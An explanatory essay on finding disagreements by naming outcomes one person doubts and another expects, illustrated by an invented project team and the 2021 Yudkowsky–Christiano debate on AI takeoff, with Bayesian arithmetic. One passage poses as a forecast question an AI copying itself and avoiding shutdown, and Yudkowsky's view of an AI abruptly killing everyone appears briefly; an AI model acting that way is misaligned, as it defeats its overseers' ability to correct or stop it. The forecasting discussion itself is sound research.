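# Finding disagreements by naming outcomes you doubt and the other side expects

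## What the method is and the problem it solves

Two people can have very different views of the future and still make much the same forecast for the next year or two, so whatever happens in those years gives nobody a reason to prefer one view to the other. One of them can bring out the difference by naming a concrete outcome that he or she doubts but thinks the other expects.

Suppose two colleagues, Mira and Tom, both say that their project will "go fine". They could go on agreeing for months. Then Mira says, "You think the first version will ship by March, and I don't." Tom does think so, because the team can reuse most of the code from an older product. Mira doubts it because the legal department took ten weeks to approve each of the last two launches. Each of them had a *model*, a picture of how something works that a person bases forecasts on. Tom's model was about how quickly programmers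 work, and Mira's was about how slowly the company approves things. Both had led to the forecast that the project would "go fine".

### The basic form and its mirror

In the basic form, A names an outcome that A doubts and believes B expects. B confirms or corrects this. A needs the reply because A is only guessing at B's model. If Tom had said that he didn't expect March either, Mira would have learned something about Tom, but they couldn't have used March to judge whose model was better. Julia Galef's *16 types of useful predictions* (2015), a list of forecasts that people can use to improve their judgment, includes two that amount to the same check. One is predicting how someone will answer a question about themselves, and the other is testing whether you understand a person's position by paraphrasing it to them.

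In the mirror form, A names an outcome that A expects and believes B doubts. Tom could have spoken first and said, "I think we'll ship by March, and you don't." Both forms produce a *contrastive prediction*, an outcome named because two people give it clearly different probabilities. The person who gives it the lower probability is the *doubter*, and the other is the *expecter*.

Suppose Tom puts the probability of a March release at 80% and Mira puts it at 25%. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so Tom's odds are 4 to 1 and Mira's are 1 to 3. Their estimates don't have to be on particular sides of 50%. If Tom said 30% and Mira 3%, Tom would still be the expecter, though he thinks a March release is unlikely, and a March release would still favour his model ten to one. People who use this method often will sometimes measure evidence in bits, with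 one bit for each doubling of the odds of one view against another. Tom and Mira also need a *resolution*, a judgment under agreed rules of whether the outcome happened. For example, they need to agree on whether a release to ten trial customers counts as shipping.

Both forms appear in a written conversation that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra held in September 2021 about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity. Christiano is a pioneer of training AI models from human feedback. Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, spent much of the conversation trying to pin down where the other two disagreed. She asked for something that GPT-4 or GPT-5, language models that OpenAI had not yet released, "shouldn't be able to do" according to Yudkowsky but could do according to Christiano. Christiano had tried the reverse form a little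 earlier, listing changes in the physical economy that he expected and thought Yudkowsky did not, such as robot cars and trucks driving everywhere and warehouses operating with half as many people. Yudkowsky also proposed that if one of them had endorsed the other's prediction, its coming true would not count as distinguishing their views.

### Why a view is tested by what it rules out

Mira's sentence was useful because Tom's model made a March release likely and hers did not. If both models had allowed for any release date, the actual date would not have been evidence for or against either one. This is an old point in the philosophy of science, and two texts explain it especially clearly.

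In *Science* (1957), a lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, the philosopher Karl Popper recalled Vienna in 1919, where his friends admired the theories of Marx, Freud and Alfred Adler because these seemed to explain everything. Popper came to see that as their weakness. He gave the example of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. A Freudian can explain both men too. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that during an eclipse the stars close to the sun would seem to have moved slightly away from it, and photographs that showed no such shift would have refuted the theory. Popper called a prediction risky if, without the theory, we would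 have expected something incompatible with the theory. He concluded that a good theory is a prohibition because "it forbids certain things to happen". He added in a footnote that about half of the shift also follows from classical physics, on one theory of light. How risky a prediction is therefore depends on what the other side would have predicted, and testing Einstein's theory against this rival meant measuring the size of the shift, since both predicted one.

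*Strong Inference* (1964), by the biophysicist John Platt, argues that some sciences advance faster than others because their scientists test rival hypotheses against each other. They write down several hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, run it, and repeat the process with those that remain. One of Platt's examples is benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. If the bonds around the ring alternate between two kinds, there should be five versions of the molecule with two substituted atoms, and if the bonds are all equivalent there should be three. Chemists found three. For daily use, Platt recommended asking of any theory, including one's own, "what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?" He told a story, perhaps apocryphal, about a chemistry professor who explains to a class why a certain bond is longer in one compound than in another.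 When a student points out that according to the table it is shorter, the professor replies that this is still easy to understand and gives a different reason. Critics have since complained that Platt idealised his favourite fields and was careless with their history, which weakens the claim that the procedure explains their success but does not affect the logic of the benzene test.

Contrastive predictions draw on both Popper and Platt but are less demanding. In Popper's account, as the philosopher John D. Norton explains, science uses only deduction. A failed prediction falsifies a theory, and a theory that passes has merely survived a severe test. Forecasts about projects or technologies seldom allow such a decisive test. A March release would surprise Mira without refuting her, since she gave it one chance in four, but it would shift the odds between her model and Tom's, which is all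 the method needs. Platt wanted each scientist to hold several hypotheses at once, an idea he took from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who warned that people grow fond of a single theory as if it were their child. People who use contrastive predictions have often each become attached to one theory in this way, so they get the rival hypothesis from the other person.

### How it differs from a forecast, a bet and an argument

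Mira can make hundreds of ordinary forecasts, such as a 95% chance that the office will be open on Monday, and score well without finding out where she and Tom disagree. Galef noticed that questions with easily available answers, such as the heights of mountains, can teach people how much confidence to place in their own judgments, but do little to improve their models of anything they care about. Galef therefore looked for questions that are both answerable and important to the person asking. A contrastive prediction must also concern a question that somebody else would answer differently.

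A bet often forces people to be specific because they have something at stake. Ben, a reader of Galef's list, described offering to bet a dollar whenever he and someone else disagreed about a fact. He had told a friend that a Boeing 747 burns 30,000 pounds of fuel an hour, and the friend didn't believe him. After haggling, they bet on whether a fully loaded 747 burns more than 10,000 pounds an hour at cruising speed. The answer was about 25,000, so Ben won, although his original number was too high. By haggling, they had found a threshold between their two estimates, which gave them a contrastive prediction. The dollar gave them a reason to haggle, but they could have found the threshold without betting.

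Some contrastive predictions make poor bets. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) considered betting on whether the world economy would grow by 10% in a single year before an AI catastrophe. The outcome separated their views, since Christiano thought it very likely and Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to reach. But as Christiano pointed out, Yudkowsky could not win such a bet until the catastrophe came, when the money would be no use to him.

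People can argue over reasons for hours without naming an event. In *Bayesian Judo* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a man at a dinner party who said that artificial intelligence was impossible because only God can make a soul. Yudkowsky did not dispute the part about souls. He asked whether building an AI would prove the man's religion false. The man replied that he had only meant that an AI could not be emotional in the way people are. Yudkowsky asked what would follow if an AI began, without a script, to talk about an emotional life like ours. The man suggested that they agree to disagree, and ended by saying that nobody can make something eternal, which Yudkowsky also believed. The questions show how quickly someone can narrow a belief once it is tied to an event. But they did not identify a disagreement. Yudkowsky tells the exchange as a story about winning, and it ends with a statement both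 men accepted. A more patient questioner might have kept asking about emotion, where the two men may have expected different things.

The method has no established name, and "contrastive prediction" is only a description. The similar-sounding term "antiprediction", from Yudkowsky's *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), refers to a different idea. It means a statement that sounds bold only because human experience has made us pay too much attention to a small range of possibilities, such as "you won't win the lottery" or "aliens won't have a sense of humour". An antiprediction doesn't require a second person who expects the opposite. A contrastive prediction also isn't always a *crux*, a question whose answer would change someone's mind on the larger matter in dispute. Mira could be wrong about March and still think, with some justification, that the legal department is too slow.

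### The dispute about takeoff

The best-documented use of the method is the 2021 discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano. They mainly discussed how suddenly AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a transition called *takeoff*.

Christiano expects the change to be fairly smooth and to show in the economy before the most powerful systems arrive. His 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, *operationalized* this view, which means turning a vague claim into one that a third party could judge true or false by a set date or, as in this case, by the order of two events. It predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years is slower than doubling in one, but it still takes growth of about 19% a year, when the world economy had lately been growing by 3 or 4%. Christiano reasons that a slightly worse version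 will come before any very powerful AI, and that people will build and use it because it will already be worth a great deal of money. By the time AI can do most AI research, he expects the industry to have trillions of dollars behind it, and in a field that crowded it is hard for anyone to leap far ahead with one clever idea.

Yudkowsky thinks the change may come abruptly, without this kind of warning. He considers it most likely that world output will stay on its usual trend until an AI kills everyone more or less at once. One reason he gives is that institutions can limit the economic effect of faster technology. A company can already design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly change the economy. Another is that a small difference can have a large effect when it crosses a threshold. The reaction in a nuclear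 pile dies away if each fission sets off an average of 0.999 new ones, but keeps growing if the average is 1.001, though the two piles are almost identical. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues, chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, yet chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

These summaries took some work to reach, including the step in which B corrects A. Christiano's essay had said that, on the fast view, annual growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky answered that his view contained no moment of 3,000% growth. The correction made his position clearer but harder to test, because it meant that he expected the growth figures to look ordinary right up to the end.

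Cotra put the difference more precisely by asking both men how likely it was that a self-improving AI would take two hours, two years, or something in between to go from below human ability to far above it. Cotra guessed that Christiano ruled out two hours while Yudkowsky considered the whole range open. Christiano agreed that he was basically at "no way" on two hours, because an AI that could do it in two years would come years earlier. Yudkowsky accepted that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years earlier. If it didn't, the faster AI could overtake it before it had finished.

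Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on the history of the aeroplane but draw opposite lessons from it. Cotra explained that on Christiano's view the Wright brothers' first flight was no great break, since it took years and a lot of investment before aircraft mattered to the travel industry. Anyone plotting the cost of travel per mile would have seen nothing unusual in 1903. Yudkowsky answered that earlier machines did not fly and this one did, and that people at the time could not have seen it coming by studying the travel industry. Each man also regards his own model as the ordinary one that fits the present world, so when either asked the other for a bold prediction about the next few years, the answer tended to disappoint. Yudkowsky asked what Christiano's view ruled out before its late stages. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's view predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand",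 so he could not tell what it ruled out either.

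## How to find an outcome that the other side expects and you doubt

Yudkowsky and Christiano both complained that the other's view ruled nothing out until the very end. They still found several outcomes on which they differed, by trying one question after another over a few days. Nobody in that conversation wrote down a procedure, but the exchanges that worked followed roughly four steps:

1. Describe the other person's view until they accept the description.
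2. List outcomes that would seem normal in their world and odd in yours.
3. Ask them for a probability, after writing down your own.
4. Keep the outcomes on which the two numbers clearly differ.

Suppose Mira starts by telling Tom, "You think the date depends on how fast the programmers work." Tom says that isn't quite right. He knows the legal department has to approve the release, but he expects the approval to be quick this time because the department has already approved the older product that most of the code comes from. Mira had assumed he was forgetting about the lawyers. She now lists four things she thinks Tom expects, and they compare numbers.

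| Outcome | Tom | Mira | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmers finish by the end of January | 90% | 85% | Drop it: both expect it |
| The legal department approves the release within three weeks | 70% | 10% | Keep it |
| The first version ships by March | 80% | 25% | Keep it |
| A second version ships by June | 5% | 5% | Drop it: Tom doubts it too |

The approval time is a better outcome to use than the March date. They disagree about it more sharply, they will know the answer sooner, and it is the reason they disagree about March. Mira would probably have missed it if she had skipped the first step, because she would have listed outcomes about programming.

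### Asking what should not happen yet

Christiano had already predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it doubled in a single year. On 21 September 2021, Yudkowsky looked for an earlier test of this view. In the transcript by Christiano and colleagues, he asked for the "least impressive thing" that Christiano's view ruled out before the four-year doubling. If the view ruled out something modest, that thing might happen years before the doubling and give people early evidence that Christiano was wrong.

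Christiano replied that the only forbidden things were those that would themselves have made the economy double. Yudkowsky later called this "overly valid". It followed so directly from Christiano's premises that it gave Yudkowsky nothing new to look for. Christiano could also name many things he merely thought wouldn't happen first, such as fully automated factories that build more factories within a year. But he guessed that Yudkowsky would respond "well duh", and Yudkowsky admitted that he would.

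Yudkowsky and Christiano had been looking for an outcome that Christiano ruled out, but in automated factories they found one that he expected and Yudkowsky doubted. Christiano expected heavy automation of factory-building before the most powerful AI arrived, though not before the four-year doubling. Yudkowsky said that if Tesla were gearing up to build a factory that could copy itself, along with its mines, chips and solar panels, they would clearly be living in the "Paulverse", the world as Christiano imagines it, and not in the "Eliezerverse". Christiano agreed, except about the mines, which he thought nobody would bother with for a long time because mining is cheap.

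Other suggestions failed because both sides doubted the outcome. Christiano proposed an AI that could pass a serious Turing test, in which practised judges try hard to tell it from a person, without being worth much to the economy. He ruled out such an AI appearing before the four-year doubling, but Yudkowsky ruled out any AI fully passing the test before the end of the world, so they dropped the idea within minutes.

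They also seemed to disagree about what it would take to improve on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Christiano thought that bigger versions with small adjustments would come to understand what was going on, while Yudkowsky expected this to need a big change in design. To find out what counted as big, Christiano described five possible changes. Yudkowsky called two large and one small, and was unsure about the other two. Christiano pointed out that by this standard researchers were already making more than one big change a year, so "a big change in design" would not separate their views. He wondered whether they really differed on how much a single change could gain, and three days later this proved to be a good guess.

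### Why both people should write their numbers down first

During the same session, Christiano mentioned how far he thought costs should fall when a company automates half the jobs in some process. Yudkowsky wished that Christiano had asked him for an estimate first, because he could no longer forget Christiano's. After that, they typed some of their estimates as hidden text that readers must click to see.

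They used this to compare guesses about spending on AI. Christiano hid a scenario in which Google spends $100 billion on training one model and the whole industry spends far more. Yudkowsky wrote that he would start to be surprised if the world spent more on the final AI project than on one factory for TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker. He also guessed that Christiano's hidden figure was about $10 trillion.

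Yudkowsky's guess was a hundred times too high for the Google scenario. But Christiano said that $10 trillion was in the range of his estimate for the whole effort, including chip manufacturing and data centres. Yudkowsky had misjudged the number but understood the general view behind it. Christiano added that he had given this estimate only after seeing Yudkowsky's, so it was weaker evidence of what he had believed beforehand.

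### Working back from the end

In a later session with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky thought that looking for bets straight away had been too ambitious. He and Christiano clearly had different pictures of the last days before superhuman AI, so he suggested starting there and working backwards. For each event along the way, they would ask whether it would feel more like living in Yudkowsky's world or Christiano's.

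Yudkowsky went first. He said that once somebody invested more than $50 billion in a model, he would feel that he was living a little more in Christiano's world. A $10 trillion training run would be much stronger evidence, as would salaries of $20 million a year for ordinary, fairly good programmers, which Cotra had brought up the day before. He thought these events were more typical of Christiano's world than of his, but they didn't contradict his own view. A corporation could simply decide to spend $50 billion on a model, and the world might still have years left.

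This worked better than asking what Christiano's view ruled out, because few views about the future rule out anything specific in the next few years, but many events are more typical of one view than another. However, Yudkowsky's examples could only count in Christiano's favour, because Christiano had not said that any of them would happen soon. Yudkowsky therefore asked Christiano, in turn, to describe events that would make him worry that Yudkowsky's view was right.

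Yudkowsky suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and he and Christiano gave different probabilities for it. Christiano added other outcomes. One was an AI that should be able to run a factory that builds factories, but that nobody uses or that barely affects the economy. Another was an AI that can fully replace human programmers while investment in improving it stays small. A third was a demonstration by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worth perhaps ten times what it had spent on research. In all of these, AI can do something valuable that people have not yet paid much to develop or use, and Christiano doubted that this gap could grow large.

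### Asking which past jumps should not happen again

Yudkowsky asked the most productive question on 24 September. Christiano had said that in a few years he would be very surprised if a clever new idea improved AI as much as spending four times more on computing power. Yudkowsky felt almost certain to win on those terms, so he thought he must have misunderstood. He asked whether the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and on which the GPT models are built, would have counted as such an idea.

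Christiano first guessed that it would not. Then he checked the original paper, which tested the design on translation. By his reading, the design matched older methods with about a hundredth of the computing power on English to German and about a tenth on English to French. Both gains were far above a factor of four, so he restated his expectation as "don't expect wins as big as transformers". Yudkowsky did expect more wins that big, and called this a very promising point of difference.

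He then asked for more past events that Christiano thought should not happen again. They agreed on AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as another example. Christiano said that such jumps become rarer as a field gets more crowded. A team that is large compared with everyone who has worked on a problem before can still make enormous progress, but a small team in a busy field should find it harder and harder. He said that translation was already fairly busy, so it would be "a significant strike" against his view if DeepMind matched Google's other AI laboratory there the next year with a tenth of the computing power. They then worked through an imaginary translation program in detail to see what Christiano would want to know about it before admitting surprise.

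This question had several advantages over the earlier ones. Both men already knew what the transformer was and roughly how big a change it had made, so they didn't have to invent an outcome and argue about what it meant. Christiano could ask himself how surprised he was instead of working out what his theory implied. He admitted that the size of the transformer's gains was some evidence against his view, though he thought it was one data point among very many. A past event that is slightly awkward for someone's view is a good place to look, because the other side can probably explain it more easily.

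But the past event has to be real. Christiano was still puzzled that the gain had been as large as a hundredfold, and Yudkowsky advised having somebody check the paper's claim before drawing any lesson from it. He said surprising claims in papers are more likely to be false than unsurprising ones.

### What a wrong guess is worth

The search continued after September. Christiano's 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* sets out a disagreement that they eventually found, about how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a comment on it, Yudkowsky stressed that they had only got there after he had named several outcomes that looked more likely in Christiano's world than in his own. He listed three of them:

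- average programmers, of about the level of an acquaintance he named, earning $10 million a year
- the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends
- somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model.

Christiano replied that he didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, or anybody to spend $10 trillion on training one model before humanity had faced the danger from misaligned AI. He suggested that they might differ on milder versions, such as training runs costing $1 billion. He was happy to bet on fast growth, though, and gave a 25% chance that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four straight years before 2045. That is less growth than Yudkowsky had named, since four years of 10% growth add up to about 46%, not a doubling.

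Of the three outcomes Yudkowsky had named, Christiano accepted only the one from his own essay, written years before. Yudkowsky had inferred the other two, and Christiano didn't expect them as Yudkowsky had stated them. If Yudkowsky had skipped the third step and waited to see whether programmers' pay reached $10 million, he would have been testing a view that Christiano didn't hold.

The corrections were still useful. Yudkowsky had reasoned that in a world with that much money in AI, some would reach ordinary programmers and a great deal would go into a single model. Christiano's answer showed that he expected the money without either result, at least before the dangerous period was over. In 2021 he had given $10 trillion as a rough estimate for the whole effort, not for training one model. He also assumed they both expected society to spend far more than $10 trillion on a single model eventually,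 so the timing mattered. Anyone who guesses wrong in this way should return to the first step and revise the description of the other view before making a new list.

### Two techniques that help, and how they differ

On the website Econlib (2011), the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check the first step. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had suggested that his own side reached its opinions by paying attention while the other side was dogmatic. Caplan, a libertarian, answered with the *Ideological Turing Test*, in which a person tries to pass for a believer in the opposing ideology, much as a computer tries to pass for a person in a Turing test. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question them all for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

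Caplan thinks that people who can pass such a test tend to be objective and wise, and that a position is less likely to be right if someone can explain it correctly and still reject it. This is doubtful, because a climate scientist may fully understand the evidence and still be unable to imitate any of the many kinds of sceptic. But the test sets a good standard for Mira, who should be able to describe Tom's view in a way that he would endorse.

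But the test measures imitation, and people can imitate a view without knowing what it predicts. In *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan wrote that he would fail on questions about current events, because he doesn't follow the news, and on questions that called for a political mood, because he is better at copying arguments than emotions. Neither weakness would stop him from guessing which forecasts a liberal would make. Yudkowsky could not have passed for Christiano in 2021, and said he had not had much luck guessing what Christiano would say. But he found their disagreement about transformers by asking him.

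*Double crux* is a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien described it in *Double crux* (2017). Two people who disagree about a statement look for a second statement that they also disagree about and that is crucial to both of their beliefs about the first. Suppose Tom wants the company to announce a March release now and Mira does not. Tom would drop the idea if he learned that legal approval would take ten weeks, and Mira would support it if she learned that approval would take three. The approval time is a double crux, so they can stop arguing about the announcement and find out whether the lawyers will be faster this time.

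The two people make their disagreement concrete, suggest possible cruxes, and check whether each one really would change their minds. One person can also try this alone when the other has never heard of the technique. The technique was still fairly new when CFAR published Sabien's essay, and Julia Galef and others were experimenting with it. Sabien marked a later version for the CFAR handbook, also called *Double Crux*, as "Preliminary/tentative". Some of the benefit may come just from giving two people something to do other than trying to win.

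A contrastive prediction doesn't have to be crucial to anybody's beliefs, so it is usually easier to find than a double crux but settles less. A double crux can be about something other than the future, such as a moral principle or a fact about the past, and then no event in the coming years would show who was right. Dan, a member of CFAR, gave examples of disagreements that suit the double crux technique, and most were about what to do rather than what would happen.

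### A long conversation that agreed on no outcome

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written dialogue between the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, shows how two people can find a crux without finding an outcome to watch for. They started much further apart than Yudkowsky and Christiano usually were on near-term questions. Demski gave a 50 or 60% chance of AI that far surpasses humans by about 2030, and Benson-Tilsen gave around 1%. Benson-Tilsen argued that such an AI needs several deep ideas that nobody has had yet, and that language models mostly repackage what people have written. Demski thought the models were already slightly creative and would become more so.

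Benson-Tilsen kept asking where Demski's confidence came from and at one point burst out, "What do you think you see???" Demski found this unproductive. He compared it to two people squinting at something far away. Bob says it is a grain silo, and Alice, who thinks it is a truck, asks him what he thinks he sees, although he has just told her. Alice would learn more by asking what colour the silo is and where its top and bottom are, or by pointing to where she sees wheels and windows. Demski suggested that they name cruxes instead.

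Later he flagged one that he thought they shared, which was whether "the important stuff" in human thinking is present both in the data that companies will soon train on and in what their models can learn to represent. If it is, more training might be enough. Otherwise, somebody has to discover it first. They did disagree about this, but neither of them turned it into something they could observe.

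To find where their forecasts diverged, Demski also asked where Benson-Tilsen first disagreed with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Benson-Tilsen didn't want to read a long piece of fiction, but said he presumably disagreed from the point where the AI starts having ideas as new as those needed to reach general intelligence. That comes late in the story. Demski then listed some milder changes he expected in the near future, such as models that use tools better and process more text at once, and asked whether Benson-Tilsen objected to any of them. Benson-Tilsen didn't address the list in his closing remarks.

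They came closest to a contrastive prediction when Demski asked for concrete predictions. Benson-Tilsen warned that asking for them can be a way to avoid the effort of understanding an abstract claim, but he repeated three things he had said language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years. They wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts of their own that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones. They wouldn't do insightful science on their own. And they wouldn't match current models after training on 300 times less data, a figure he later thought should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000. He doubted these outcomes, and Demski might well have expected them. But Demski never gave a probability for any of them, so they stayed at the second step.

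Demski lowered his estimate from 50% to about 30% after writing out what would have to go right before 2030. He noticed that AI companies had been finding a major new way of training models only about once every two years, which left time for just one or two more before AI would have to be a serious help with the research. Benson-Tilsen ended by saying that he still couldn't pass an Ideological Turing Test on how anyone got to 30%. So the argument changed Demski's estimate a lot, but it didn't give either of them an event that could later show whether the change was right.

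In the comments, a reader asked why nobody had mentioned AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs and had found new solutions to mathematical problems. Benson-Tilsen didn't think it was much evidence about general intelligence. Demski said he had assumed it wouldn't meet Benson-Tilsen's standard, and that it hadn't surprised him either. His assumption was correct, and AlphaEvolve didn't help distinguish their views. Another reader later asked whether AI solutions to open mathematical problems had changed Benson-Tilsen's mind. "Very little", he answered, because proving something new is a much broader category than inventing a concept that mathematicians want to use. He said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many such concepts straight from a model's reasoning and building on them.

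Two other commenters got further in a few lines. Cole Wyeth doubted the short timelines because language models were so bad at acting on their own, for instance at running a vending machine business. He said that if they began to act competently, he would give short timelines at least a 75% chance. Another commenter asked what would count and suggested messy software jobs that take a skilled person a week. Wyeth said that even realistic software tasks of 8 to 16 hours would change his mind. He had already offered the *AI 2027* team a bet on this, which they had not taken up.

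## How much one named outcome can show

Suppose the legal department approves the release within three weeks. Tom had put the chance of this at 70% and Mira had put it at 10%, so the quick approval favours Tom's model. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing probabilities in response to evidence, shows by how much. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after the outcome = odds before the outcome × likelihood ratio

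The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that one view gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other view gave it. If the approval comes within three weeks, the ratio is 70/10, or 7, in favour of Tom's model. A colleague who had thought the two models equally likely should then favour Tom's by 7 to 1, and one who had favoured Mira's by 14 to 1 should still favour it, but only by 2 to 1. If the approval takes longer than three weeks, the ratio is 3 in favour of Mira's model, because Mira gave a delay a 90% chance and Tom gave it 30%.

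Over many questions it is easier to add than to multiply, so people take the logarithm of the ratio to base 2, which gives the evidence in bits. If the expecter gives the outcome probability p and the doubter gives it q, then:

- if the outcome happens, the expecter gains log2(p/q) bits
- if it doesn't happen, the doubter gains log2((1 − q)/(1 − p)) bits.

Quick approval is therefore worth 2.8 bits to Tom, and slow approval would be worth 1.6 to Mira. The forecasting company Mantic explains that the forecasting site Metaculus multiplies this scale by 100, so beating another forecaster by one bit is worth 100 points there.

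### What to expect from 16% against 8%

Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025 at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16% and calculated that Yudkowsky would gain one bit of "epistemic credit" if it happened, while Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit if it didn't. Yudkowsky gave a win twice the probability that Christiano did (16/8), which is worth one bit. Christiano gave the opposite outcome only about 1.10 times the probability that Yudkowsky did (92/84), which is worth about 0.13 bits. Christiano would gain so little because Yudkowsky also thought a gold medal was unlikely.

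These figures don't show how much the two men should have expected to learn, because that also depends on how likely each result was. If 16% is the right probability, Yudkowsky gains a bit 16% of the time and loses 0.13 bits the rest of the time:

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits

If 8% is right, Christiano's average gain is:

0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.04 bits

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For a forecast of a and a rival forecast of b, it is the average evidence in favour of a when a is right:

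KL(a, b) = a × log2(a/b) + (1 − a) × log2((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes 4.3 bits of evidence. If Yudkowsky's probabilities are right, each question like this one provides about 0.05 bits, so it would take about 87 independent questions. It would take about 106 if Christiano's are right, at 0.04 bits each. These are averages, so even after 87 questions on which 16% was the right probability, there would be about a one-in-six chance that the evidence still favoured 8%.

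Other pairs of probabilities do much better:

| Expecter | Doubter | Bits if it happens | Bits if it doesn't | Average bits if the expecter is right | Average bits if the doubter is right | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8% | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 87 or 106 |
| 54% | 46% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.02 | about 230 |
| 67% | 33% | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 13 |
| 80% | 40% | 1 | 1.58 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 9 or 8 |
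| 80% | 20% | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4 |

Neither the difference nor the ratio between two people's probabilities for an outcome is by itself a good guide to how much information to expect from it. The gap between 54% and 46% is eight percentage points, the same as between 16% and 8%, but the first pair yields less than half as much expected information. 80% is twice 40%, just as 16% is twice 8%, but 80% against 40% yields about ten times as much, because the outcome happens more often and its absence is also informative. When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed betting on economic growth, Christiano guessed that they would get more expected information from disagreements about more probable events.

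Christiano suspected that if an AI won a gold medal, Yudkowsky would want more credit than he would get if he had said 67% and Christiano 33%. By this arithmetic, the credit is one bit either way. Christiano said that if Yudkowsky wanted more, he should state a higher probability in advance, so that Christiano would also gain more if no AI won gold.

Yudkowsky would have had no reason to exaggerate. Suppose he believed a gold medal had a 16% chance but announced 30%. He would then have gained 1.9 bits if there was a gold medal and lost 0.39 bits if there wasn't, and by his own estimate the loss was five times as likely. His expected result would have been a loss of 0.03 bits, compared with a gain of 0.05 bits from announcing 16%.

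### Why a wide gap is not enough

Suppose Tom gives a 90% chance that the company will change its coffee supplier by March, and Mira gives 10%. Whether or not it does, the result will favor the better forecast by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, which is more than three bits of evidence, but it won't be evidence about programmers or lawyers. The likelihood ratio shows which forecast did better. It supports a person's model only to the extent that the forecast came from that model.

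*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives a real example from a study in which people worried about AI and sceptics were asked to look for questions that would change their minds. The median worried participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 10%, one of the widest gaps in the study. But the median worried participant put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 21% whether or not the government required testing, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1% either way. The outcome will therefore show which group understood American politics better, but both groups can keep their views about AI.

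Christiano judged his own bet with Yudkowsky in the same way. He thought a gold medal would raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he called the bet mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result would provide little evidence about the nature of intelligence. It would also provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. He thought many other questions did bear on these matters, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't found one they disagreed on.

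An outcome can also concern the right subject but set its threshold at an uninformative level. AI systems did win gold in 2025, by solving five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had solved, so the contest left the range in between untested. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had suggested beforehand that the colour of the medal would not be the informative part. The gold medal still provides one bit of evidence favouring the 16% forecast over the 8% forecast, since the two men made them years earlier. But by the summer of 2025, anyone following the field already knew most of what the medal showed.

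### Two measures of a question's value

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to compare questions by how much they bore on the larger dispute. They called the larger question U, which in their study was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and they called the event that might change someone's mind C. The *value of information* (VOI) of C is the amount that a person expects to learn about U by finding out whether C happens:

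VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

One of their examples is a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will be copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030. If that happens, the forecaster's estimate of the risk will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will fall to 15.7%. The rise is worth 0.026 bits and the fall 0.009 bits, so the value of information is:

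0.35 × 0.026 + 0.65 × 0.009 ≈ 0.015 bits

Rosenberg and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, so their figures are about 0.3 times as large as they would be in bits. To make these small numbers easier to interpret, they divide each one by the most that any question could be worth, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For this forecaster, that maximum is 0.72 bits, so the question about AI copying itself gives about 2% of it.

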